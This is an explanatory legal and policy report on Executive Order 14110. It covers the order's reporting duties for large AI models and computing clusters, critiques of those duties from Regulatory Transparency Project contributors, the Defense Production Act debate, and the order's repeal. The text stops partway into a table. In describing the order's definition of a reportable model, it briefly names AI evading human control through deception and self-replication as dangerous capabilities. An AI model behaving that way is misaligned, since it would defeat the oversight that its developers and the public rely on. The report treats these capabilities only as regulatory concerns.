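# The Federalist Society's Regulatory Transparency Project on Biden's AI Executive Order 14110 and its repeal

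## What did Executive Order 14110 require, and what did the Regulatory Transparency Project publish on it?

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was his main directive on artificial intelligence (AI). It assigned AI tasks to dozens of federal agencies and called for developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the Commerce Department. President Donald Trump repealed it on Inauguration Day, 20 January 2025, as the law firm Mintz recorded in *President Trump Starts First Week with AI Executive Orders and Investments* (2025).

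The Regulatory Transparency Project (RTP) was a programme of the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. It published podcasts, webinars and papers on the costs and benefits of regulation. Some of RTP's regular speakers on technology criticised the order, though mostly outside RTP.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. The president can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing statute confers, so an order can tell the Department of Energy what to work on first, but it cannot give the department money or authority that Congress has withheld. An order does not by itself bind private companies, and the government needs a statute to compel them. Because Congress does not vote on executive orders, a later president can cancel one without Congress.

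The wording of the Biden Administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) shows these limits. Agencies were to follow its principles "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The Secretary of Energy was to carry out a plan for AI testing tools only "to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations". The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, because Congress gave them some independence from the White House. Biden could only encourage them to take steps such as considering whether to make security guidance for critical infrastructure mandatory.

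### The work it gave to agencies

Most of the order concerned the government's own work. In their Congressional Research Service summary, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. The summary follows the order's eight policy areas: safety and security, innovation and competition, support for workers, bias and civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, government use of AI, and international leadership. Safety and security accounted for 27 requirements.

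The order gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage cybersecurity risks from AI. The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had 90 days to streamline visas for foreigners coming to work or study in AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and testing it.

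Some of these agency directives could lead to binding rules. The order told Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's existing framework for managing AI risk into its safety guidelines for critical infrastructure. White House officials were then to coordinate steps to mandate all or part of those guidelines "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Critics of the order questioned whether such directives amounted to regulation without Congress.

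### The reporting requirement in section 4.2

Section 4.2 affected private companies much more directly. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require certain reports from them. He based this requirement on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct, support and gather information from industry for national defense. Critics disputed whether the statute authorizes such a requirement.

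The duty to report on models fell on companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", a potential dual-use foundation model. The Biden Administration defined this term partly by how a model is made and partly by what it can do:

- Its developer trains it on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which the model learns from the data without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and it works in a wide range of contexts.
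- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with a dangerous ability of this kind met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop users from reaching it.

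A company in this position had to report to the government "on an ongoing basis". It had to describe its current and planned training of such models, including the physical and digital security around the training process. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them. Weights are the parameters a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has in effect stolen the model. Finally, the company had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and any steps it had taken to fix those flaws.

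NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. In that interim form, the clause reads as requiring companies to disclose tests but not to run them. Section 4.2 also did not create a licence, so a company that filed its reports could train and release a model without waiting for the government's approval.

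The order also required any company, individual or other entity that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This applied whether or not the owner trained a model on it.

A developer cannot know in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, but it can estimate how much arithmetic the training will take. The order therefore used computing power as a working test. Commerce was to define the technical conditions that triggered reporting and to update them regularly. In the meantime these thresholds applied:

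- for most models, training that used more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic);
- for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, more than 10²³ operations;
- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, on machines in a single datacenter with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

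A cluster just large enough to be reportable could produce a reportable model in roughly a month. At its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, the cluster would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs never reach that maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, the same job would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

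A smaller cluster running at a tenth of the speed and the same 40% utilisation could also produce such a model in about 290 days, and the developer would have to report the model but not the cluster. The larger cluster in the example would pass the biological threshold of 10²³ operations in about 17 minutes at full speed, or 42 minutes at 40% utilisation.

Harris and Jaikaran noted in April 2024 that the general threshold was above most models. They cited an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, fell just under it. The requirement targeted the next generation of models, which is why it also covered companies that only intended to build one.

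In Section 4.2, Biden also told Commerce to propose regulations for American cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Providers would have to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, and they would have to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The legal basis for these rules was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute on national emergencies with foreign causes, so objections to the use of the DPA do not apply to them.

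### The Federalist Society and RTP

The Federalist Society's *What is the Regulatory Transparency Project?*, a short introductory video, presents RTP as a way to promote "a national conversation about the benefits and costs" of federal, state and local regulation. RTP had working groups on subjects such as privacy and antitrust, but its main outlet on AI was a podcast called Fourth Branch, after a common nickname for the administrative agencies. The podcast's series included Explainers, which were mostly interviews; Deep Dives, which were panel discussions that often began as webinars; and Tech Roundups, which covered technology policy. AI was a small part of its coverage. By mid-2024 the Federalist Society's *RTP's Fourth Branch Podcast* had reached 382 episodes, and the latest ones dealt with matters such as investment rules, veterans' health care and sex discrimination in schools.

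RTP billed the podcast as experts discussing the "pros and cons" of regulation. The guest lists for AI episodes only partly fit that description. The same few people recur, and several are wary of new rules: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute. Thierer and Chilson sometimes appeared with no opponent. Other panels were more mixed. In August 2025, Chilson discussed the Trump administration's AI plans with Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at Biden's White House science office, according to the Federalist Society's biography.

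RTP's event pages carry a standing disclaimer that "the Federalist Society takes no position on particular legal or public policy issues". Opinions belong to the speakers, so Thierer's arguments on the podcast are his own and not positions of RTP or the Society.

It is unclear when or why RTP ended. By November 2026 the Federalist Society's page on the project said that it "was a nonprofit, nonpartisan effort", where an earlier page had used "is". Yet the newer page still listed new items under the project's name, including one about a court ruling of September 2026. The Cato Institute's *The Impact of AI on the Age Verification Debate* (2026) also records an episode of the podcast from 6 March 2026, more than a year after the order was repealed.

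### What they published, in order of date

The following items concern the order, the debate leading up to it or the policy that followed. Several of the earlier dates come from the Federalist Society's list of Thierer's contributions.

- 21 December 2022, RTP: Explainer 44, on AI innovation and regulation, with Huddleston, Thierer and Hodan Omaar.
- 26 May 2023, RTP: the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 18*. Chilson and Thierer went through the ideas raised at a Senate hearing, from voluntary efforts by industry to licensing and a global AI regulator.
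- 5 June 2023, Federalist Society blog: a post by Thierer and Chilson on the problem with AI licensing and an "FDA for Algorithms", that is, an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.
- 13 June 2023, other Federalist Society work: the Federalist Society's *New Voices in Administrative Law* (2023), a webinar in which three judicial law clerks discussed the emerging debates on AI regulation.
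- 6 June 2024, other Federalist Society work: the Federalist Society's *AI Policy Roundup* (2024), a panel of nearly an hour on Order 14110 and the growing activity in the states. The speakers were Thierer, Aram Gavoor, Johnathan Smith and Keith Sonderling, and the organiser was the Society's Administrative Law & Regulation Practice Group.
- 8 October 2024, other Federalist Society work: the Federalist Society's *The Future of Law in an AI World* (2024), a symposium in Washington.
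- 23 October 2024, RTP: RTP's Fourth Branch Podcast's *Deep Dive 299* (2024), on the use of AI in rulemaking.
- Early 2025, RTP: a discussion between Chilson, Ashkhen Kazaryan and John Villasenor, which the Federalist Society listed under the project, on the $500 billion AI investment that Trump had just announced.
- 2025, RTP: the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 25*, with Dean Ball, Sunny Gandhi and Kevin Frazier on state AI laws.
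- 2025, RTP: the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 26*, with Frazier and Gavoor on the second Trump administration's AI policy.
- Mid-2025, RTP: the R Street Institute's *Tech Roundup Episode 27*, with Scott Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Thierer on a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.
- 14 August 2025, RTP: Deep Dive 307, which the Federalist Society presented as a debate on whether Trump's AI Action Plan offered "green lights or guardrails", with Chilson, Ramzanali, Mario Loyola and Frazier.

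The Regulatory Transparency Project's known work on AI from the months when the order was in force dealt with related subjects. Around early 2024, its site carried an episode on AI and copyright. In May 2024, a panel on a federal privacy bill discussed regulating algorithmic decisions. The Federalist Society's *How Does AI Affect Rulemaking?* (Deep Dive 299) describes a panel on AI as a tool for people who write regulations, rather than on regulating AI. The project's catalogue is large, so it may well have published something on Order 14110 that has since become hard to find.

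The panel that clearly addressed the order was held in June 2024, and its description calls the order "the most far-reaching presidential action in AI". A practice group ran the panel, not RTP, although Thierer was on it and the Society released it as a podcast. A practice group is a standing section of the Society for one field of law, and it runs its own events separately from RTP.

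## Did the Defense Production Act authorize the reporting requirement?

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the reporting requirement in section 4.2. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Act authorized it. The Act gives the president broad power to demand information, and critics were mostly wrong to treat it as a wartime law. They had better reason to doubt that it covers open-ended reporting on the safety of a commercial technology.

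RTP appears not to have published anything devoted to this question. The detailed arguments came from an RTP contributor, Chilson (2024), in his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, and from others elsewhere. The closest RTP item is *The Defense Production Act During War and Peacetime*, a Federalist Society podcast interview with J. Kennerly Davis, a former deputy attorney general of Virginia, about the Act's history and recent presidents' use of it. The episode almost certainly predates the order, because it is Explainer 37 in a series that had reached number 44 by December 2022.

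### What the Act lets a president do

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 so that American industry could meet the needs of the Korean War. The original law went well beyond supply. It let the president requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain:

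- Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other orders.
- Title III lets the president pay for more production, through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies.
- Title VII holds the definitions and a mixture of other powers, including section 705, the power to obtain information.

Title I is the best-known part of the Defense Production Act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump used it to direct General Motors and General Electric to make ventilators. Mehra (2025) recounts this in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University.

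Section 705 is a closer match for Section 4.2 than either of the first two titles, because the government was neither ordering AI models nor paying anyone to build them. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. The president must consider the information "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. Congress added that this power "includes" gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

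Biden cited the Act as a whole, without naming a section. Chilson complained about this in his testimony and had to infer that section 705 was the most likely basis. The Commerce Department confirmed six months later that section 705 was the basis.

### How Commerce applied section 705

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls, first surveyed companies it had identified as building or planning very large models. It issued the mandatory questions on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. On 11 September it published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required regular reporting.

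Under the rule, a company that expected to cross one of the computing thresholds within six months would have notified BIS by email each quarter. BIS would have sent it questions on the subjects listed in section 4.2. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing from its answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. Once it had nothing more to report, it would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

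Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. The companies' answers would have been confidential, because the Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense.

The notice also contains the fullest legal defense of section 4.2, and Commerce built it in four steps:

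1. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI. The government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build the most capable models, in case it has to stimulate development.
2. An unreliable model could cause fatal accidents in military use, so the government needs to know how developers test their models.
3. Enemies could disable or manipulate a poorly protected model, so it needs to know about security.
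4. Adversaries might use such models to develop weapons, so it needs to know which dangerous abilities developers have found. It can then decide whether the defense industry needs investment or better safeguards against theft and misuse.

The first step is routine under the DPA. The second and third are what a careful buyer would ask, although the government was demanding answers from companies that might never sell to it. The fourth fits the DPA least well. Whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen is plainly a security question, but the government would learn little from the answer about what American industry can supply.

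Neither of the main critics addressed this reasoning. Chilson testified before Commerce published it, and Mehra wrote afterwards but does not discuss the proposed rule.

### Is the Act only for emergencies?

Chilson testified on 21 March 2024, at a hearing transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Adam Thierer and Jennifer Huddleston testified on the same side. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, whom the Democratic minority had invited, defended the order.

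Chilson said the DPA "empowers the President in emergencies to spur defense-related production", and he saw no emergency in AI. Progress had been fast, he argued, but it built on decades of work on neural networks, and the United States was already ahead. He thought ordinary legislation should address most of the harms Biden listed, such as fraud, bias and lost jobs. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, added that AI was not going away, so powers based on an AI emergency would have "no logical sunset".

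The text of the Act does not support the premise that it applies only in emergencies. Mehra, who also thinks Biden exceeded his authority, quotes the Act's statement that supplies should be available "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". Past presidents have not read the Act as limited to emergencies either. Eisenhower used it to expand mining for the national stockpile, and Reagan used it to develop fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons.

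A bill now before Congress also suggests that Title I of the DPA does not currently require an emergency, since the bill would add that requirement. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would allow a president to use Title I only after the declaration of a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present, the Congressional Research Service explains, the president can use it whenever he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

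Even if Chilson was right that there was no emergency in March 2024, that would therefore not settle whether the Act authorized the reporting requirement. The same goes for the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, which questioned whether any model could pose the risks that Biden cited and noted that a prize for an AI able to win gold at the Math Olympiad was still unclaimed. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. But section 705 allows the government to ask what industry can do before anyone knows how dangerous those capabilities are.

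### Is the Act only about supply?

Chilson's claim about supply is much stronger than his claim about emergencies. He pointed out that the Act deals only with the danger that American industry might be unable to provide what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. Nobody thought America was running short of AI. He told the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability that, if anything, the White House seemed worried about an oversupply. Thierer said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a law that encourages production into one that restrains it. Twenty state attorneys general had made a similar objection in a letter to Commerce in February 2024.

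The Act's history helps their argument. In 1953 Congress dropped the powers that let a president regulate the wider economy, and most of what it kept concerns supply.

Defenders can point to the Act's broad definition of national defense, which includes energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", as well as the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress defined that infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems whose loss would gravely damage security, the economy or public health. Commerce also relied on a passage in the Act that links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support the national defense.

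These provisions make it easy to bring AI within the Act, but they do not show that the president can use the Act for every AI-related purpose. A broad definition of national defense widens the range of goods and services whose supply the president may secure, but setting safety rules for those goods is different from securing their supply.

Chilson's point about the lack of a shortage is also weaker than he wanted. The government surveys an industry partly to find out whether it has a shortage, and the survey is still lawful if it finds none.

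Mehra makes the related objection that Biden justified the reports by "vague concerns about ethical development, transparency, and algorithmic bias". This fairly describes the order's general statements of purpose but is less fair to section 4.2, whose definition of a reportable model refers to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the evasion of human control.

### Surveys or continuing oversight?

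The hardest question is how far section 705 reaches. Chilson noted that the government mostly uses it for "industrial base assessments", which show where Title III money could expand production. He argued that section 4.2 of the order would not expand production and would mainly create "reams of filings" and a precedent for regulation by the president alone.

At the hearing, Representative Tim Burchett asked whether anyone had used the Act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. "Not that I am aware of," Thierer replied. Chilson had heard of requests to AI companies under the order but knew of no earlier case. Those answers were mistaken, and they are hard to reconcile with Chilson's written remark about assessments. BIS has a standing programme of surveying companies under section 705. According to the Federal Register notice, it conducts these surveys at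 the request of bodies such as the Defense Department and NASA, and asks companies about their finances, supply chains, staff, research and technology.

Later in the hearing Chilson made a narrower claim that holds up better. He said he had never seen the Act used "for a regulatory purpose", to make a technology safer or more limited. The AI rule differed from the usual survey in ways that support him. BIS says that its surveys help to measure an industry's performance and warn of declining manufacturing, and that some include "a few non-standard questions". In the AI rule, the unusual questions, about safety tests and security, were central. Companies would also have had to keep reporting for as long as they trained models above the threshold, and BIS could have asked about other topics, because the rule listed topics that its questions had to cover but did not limit them to those.

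The wording of section 705 supports arguments on both sides. Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that they are an example of the power and not its limit. Mehra accepts that this language would give a president "significant discretion", but adds that the information must still help administer the Act, and so must relate to the supply of things needed for defense.

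Mehra uses *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* to show how a court might test this. In that case, the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under the Procurement Act, another broadly worded statute. The court required a clear "nexus", or link, between the order and the statute's purposes, not just a possible benefit. Mehra derives three conditions for an AI order under the DPA: a concrete link to national defense capabilities, a focus on specific threats, and measures tied to tangible defense needs.

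The Defense Production Act probably authorized parts of section 4.2. Counting the companies able to build advanced models and locating the computing clusters they would need looks like a study of industrial capacity. Questions about the security of models that the armed forces may come to depend on are reasonably related to supply. The demand for test results on biological weapons or self-replication is harder to defend without the fourth step of Commerce's argument. A court might well have upheld some of the questions and rejected others.

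Mehra also concedes more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Its examples of lawful uses of the DPA include paying for autonomous weapons and protecting the supply of chips, but also "requiring developers to evaluate and train their AI models" to counter hostile uses such as cyberattacks. That would intrude more on a developer's work than section 4.2, which required only reports. Mehra also expects that courts would defer to President Trump if he made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. So Mehra accepts compulsory disclosure under the DPA but objects to Biden's reasons for it, which Commerce had by then partly repaired. Chilson thinks the Act does not authorize this kind of oversight at all, so better reasons would not answer his objection.

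Other complaints at the hearing concerned policy more than law. Mace warned that a government collection of AI secrets would attract spies, and recalled that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email the year before. That risk is serious and arguably burdens companies more than the paperwork does, but it doesn't affect what section 705 permits.

### Did a step this large need Congress?

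Chilson argued on constitutional grounds that only Congress makes laws, and that a president cannot act first with "merely a general reference to the DPA" while Congress is considering AI bills. Huddleston likewise saw a threat to the separation of powers. Mehra cited the major questions doctrine, under which courts look for clear authorization from Congress before accepting that an agency has a power of great economic or political significance. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Supreme Court also told judges to consider the "history and breadth" of the power an agency asserts.

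The Democrats at the hearing responded by pointing to Congress's failure to legislate. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said that none of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned had become law, and argued that the failure of one branch "creates a vacuum that almost demands the others act". Turner Lee said that the White House had turned to the DPA "in absence of congressional action", and Ayanna Pressley said that congressional delay had forced Biden to act. This is the weakest legal argument on either side, because a president gains no power when a bill fails, as William Timmons, a Republican, told Connolly. None of the order's defenders at the hearing mentioned section 705.

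The order's defenders could have replied that Congress had already acted by giving the president an express power to require reports. If the order's reports fall within that power, this reply answers Chilson's point about usurping Congress, so his constitutional argument adds little to the statutory one.

The major questions argument depends on scale, for which the critics had less evidence. Mehra admits to having no cost figures and suggests that compliance could be expensive and delay products. Commerce estimated a total of 5,000 hours across at most 15 well-resourced companies, which suggests a modest burden even if the estimate was too low. Mehra also notes that courts have usually applied the doctrine to agency regulations and have been more deferential on national security. Commerce was about to issue a regulation, which would have removed the first obstacle. The critics' strongest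 argument under the doctrine is that the requirement was novel.

### What happened to the rule

Nobody seems to have tested this in court. Soon after Biden signed the order, Charles Blanchard, a partner in national security law at Arnold & Porter, told *Time* that the use of the DPA was "very aggressive" and that developers could challenge it, but he thought they were unlikely to sue. He also thought that government action against a developer "would be a stretch". His remarks appear in Arnold & Porter's *AI Executive Order Could Be Open to Legal Challenge*. They suggest that section 4.2 could work as long as companies chose to cooperate, however a judge might have ruled on it.

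The proposed rule was open for comment until 11 October 2024. That November, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), as a proposal, and there is no sign that Commerce ever completed it. Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 removed the instruction behind the rule. It left in place section 705 and a 2012 order that delegates the section's power to Commerce, so a later administration could try again.

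### The Trump administration and the Act

In February 2026 the DPA returned to AI policy, this time in a Pentagon ultimatum to the AI company Anthropic (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press). The dispute was over limits the company wanted on military use of its models. According to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed on National Security Law Today Podcast* (2026), lawyers were soon debating whether existing law, including the DPA, could compel a technology company to cooperate.

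The Pentagon does not appear to have followed through under the DPA. It instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and courts have split over that designation without interpreting the DPA. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a California judge found the designation to be retaliation for the company's public criticism. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals panel in Washington let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's models out of its supply chain.

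The episode gives some support to a warning from the 2024 hearing. Mace had asked whether the government could reuse Biden's justification to demand sensitive information from any new industry, and Chilson replied that the order contained "no limiting principle" and that others would "continue to walk down this road". A Republican administration later threatened to use the same Act in a dispute with an AI company. But the Act's central purpose is supply, which includes making a company serve the military, so the Pentagon did not need Biden's reading of section 705 to make its threat. Even if the threat was far more coercive than a quarterly reporting requirement, it was arguably closer to the statute.

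Elsewhere, the administration has used the Act freely to increase production. In October 2026, Trump invoked it to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, Cato Institute, 2026) criticises presidents of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". These uses fit Chilson's view that the Act is for production, but they make it harder to argue that its language is narrow.

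Congress has renewed the Act through short extensions. It lapsed in October 2025, and a law passed that November revived it until 30 January 2026. The annual defense authorization then extended it to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 705 is not one of the few provisions that have no expiry date. Trump's October memorandum, and the spending that Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described the same day, suggest that Congress has extended the Act again, though the terms are unclear. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April, would renew it until 2031. Congress could use any renewal to settle whether section 705 covers the safety of AI models.

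## Did the order's directives to agencies amount to regulation without Congress?

The directives generally did not amount to regulation without Congress. Agencies answered most of them with reports, advice and rules for the government itself. Four of the results the White House highlighted after a year put legal duties on private parties, and of those four, only the reporting requirement for large AI models began with the order. The critics had a better case about pressure that stops short of a legal duty, but they offered little evidence of such pressure.

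### The warnings before the order

Thierer and Chilson had settled views on AI regulation before Biden's order, and RTP published the fullest statement of them on 2 November 2022, almost a year earlier. Chilson and Thierer (2022), in *The Coming Onslaught of "Algorithmic Fairness" Regulations*, predicted "one of the most significant expansions of economic and social regulation" in recent history. They pointed to a Federal Trade Commission proceeding that asked about algorithmic discrimination, the administration's plans for an AI bill of rights, and many bills in Congress. One of these, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, would have made larger companies assess the automated systems they use for important decisions and file the results with the Commission. Chilson and Thierer also criticised Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley, whose bill would have made large technology companies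 prove through outside audits that their algorithms were politically unbiased.

Chilson and Thierer objected most to making developers show that a system was harmless before releasing it, which they said would treat developers as "guilty until proven innocent". They also doubted that certification could work. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from data, so certifying the algorithm alone would not show how the system performs in use. Developers release new versions weekly or even daily, and certification would slow them to "the speed of government". For the likely cost, Chilson and Thierer cited a European Commission estimate that a quality management system under the draft AI Act would cost $193,000 to $330,000 to set up and $71,400 a year to maintain.

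The argument about data is a reason not to certify an untrained algorithm, but a regulator could test the finished system instead. The argument about updates is harder to answer, since each new version might need a new test.

They wanted voluntary audits and existing remedies, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law, instead of certification. If an algorithm seemed biased, they wrote, "we already have many layers of anti-discrimination regulations". This is relevant to judging the order because much of what agencies later did was explain how those same regulations apply to AI.

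By the spring of 2023 senators were discussing licences for powerful AI systems. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and other witnesses supported at least some of the proposed regulations. Chilson and Thierer discussed the hearing ten days later in RTP's Tech Roundup 18. According to the Federalist Society's description, they considered whether AI raised new questions or regulators "already have the tools they need", and what harm over-regulation might do.

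Thierer and Chilson (2023) argued in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published on the Society's blog on 5 June, that a new AI agency would have no expertise of its own. Every industry uses AI, and someone who can judge its risks in policing may know nothing about its risks in music. The people who understand each field already work in existing agencies, so a single regulator for all of AI would become "a shadow legislator". They also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. Today's leading AI companies could help write the first rules and use them to raise the costs of rivals, including open-source developers.

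Thierer and Chilson expected Congress to settle for mandatory audits if it could not agree on an agency, and they opposed those too. Unlike an accountant checking whether a ledger adds up, an auditor of an algorithm has to decide how much accuracy to give up for privacy or safety, and that question has no scientifically correct answer.

Carpenter (2024), a Harvard scholar of drug regulation, offers some support for their doubts about licensing. Carpenter concluded that FDA-style approval, "simplistically applied", would suit the most advanced AI models badly, partly because regulators would struggle to define the product and the harms are deeply uncertain.

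None of this is a strong objection to the order Biden signed that October. He created no licence or AI regulator and divided the work among existing agencies. Thierer and Chilson had themselves advised policymakers to "look first to how to supplement existing agencies". But they said the government should first study each use of AI and find serious risks that neither markets nor current law addressed. Many of Biden's directives asked for such studies, but others went ahead without them.

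### The June 2024 forum

At the practice group's AI Policy Roundup on 6 June 2024, Thierer said the administration's AI policy included "efforts at indirect unilateral regulation without Congress even authorizing or interacting", according to the Federalist Society's transcript. He said the order encouraged agencies to investigate how they might oversee or regulate AI, using "existing authority or maybe new authority".

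His main example was the administration's interest in AI audits and impact assessments. He quoted a senior official's remark that "an army of auditors is needed", and said that such a system would have no clear basis in statute and would depend on a broad reading of old laws. This is weak evidence about the order, because the Commerce Department had opened its inquiry into AI accountability before June 2023, when Thierer and Chilson complained about it on the blog. The White House's later account of what agencies had achieved under the order also does not include a general duty to audit private AI systems.

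Thierer instead proposed a "learning period moratorium", which he had also recommended to Congress that week. Lawmakers would hold off on any AI commission, licensing regime or "massive new forms of liability". Meanwhile the government would rely on civil rights law, its powers against unfair and deceptive business practices, its power to recall defective products, and tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Congress would first list the powers agencies already had, then fill any gaps.

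He wanted to wait because lawmakers did not yet understand the technology and Congress had already passed three different definitions of AI. That morning, 755 AI bills were pending in the country, 642 of them in the states. He also feared losing ground to China, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. The R Street Institute noted that the House passed a version of the idea in 2025, in a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

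Keith Sonderling was then a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. He had also given the keynote at an RTP event on AI and employment law in April 2023 (Regulatory Transparency Project, *Deep Dive Episode 259*, 2023). At the forum, he supported a good part of Thierer's case. Civil rights laws were "old, but they're not outdated", he said, because the EEOC regulates employment decisions whether a person or a program makes them. Investigators do not need to understand the code. Managers rarely admit that they rejected someone for being a woman, but an AI hiring tool may keep a record of what the employer asked it to look for.

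Sonderling also thought an executive order could not let the EEOC regulate the technology itself, because only Congress could grant that authority. He thought Biden could tell agencies to appoint chief AI officers, but only Congress could create and fund new senior posts. The evidence supports him. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 89% of publicly named chief AI officers were doing the job on top of another one. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically asked for AI money in their 2025 budget requests.

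Sonderling noted that employees generally have 300 days to complain to the EEOC, and that few applicants know an algorithm has assessed them. The EEOC receives more than 80,000 new complaints a year, and its form has no box for AI. He did not expect many cases until states and foreign governments made employers disclose their use of these tools. If he is right, the existing law Thierer wanted to rely on would work better with some of the new AI rules that a moratorium would postpone.

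Johnathan Smith had left the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division about a month earlier. He agreed that agencies should be patient and that they knew too little about AI, though he said they were now hiring technologists. As an example of applying an old law to new technology, he cited the department's Fair Housing Act case against Meta, in which it alleged that Facebook showed people different housing advertisements depending on their race. In the settlement, Meta took down one algorithm and built a system to reduce such differences.

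Smith nevertheless opposed an official pause. He said some businesses take advantage when they know that no regulation is coming, and he worried that a moratorium would send the message "Grab all you can". Thierer would presumably answer that existing law stays in force throughout. That is a good answer where existing law covers the harm and the victim can detect it, but according to Sonderling, victims in hiring often cannot detect it.

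### What the agencies produced

The plainest charge of regulation without Congress came from outside the Federalist Society. *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators*, a commentary from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, predicted that "the teeth of the order will come from the agencies making rules". Those rules would have the force of law, and courts might strike them down under the major questions doctrine.

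Agencies, like the president, need a statute behind any rule that binds private companies. Guidance isn't binding. Agencies use it to recommend good practice or explain how they read the law, and a company that ignores it is in legal trouble only if it breaks the underlying law.

In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, had checked 13 requirements on AI management and hiring and found all of them fully implemented, according to Wang and colleagues. The table sorts some of the main results the White House listed.

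| Kind of result | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reports | Treasury on AI and security in the financial sector; Energy on risks to the power grid; Commerce on AI models with widely available weights |
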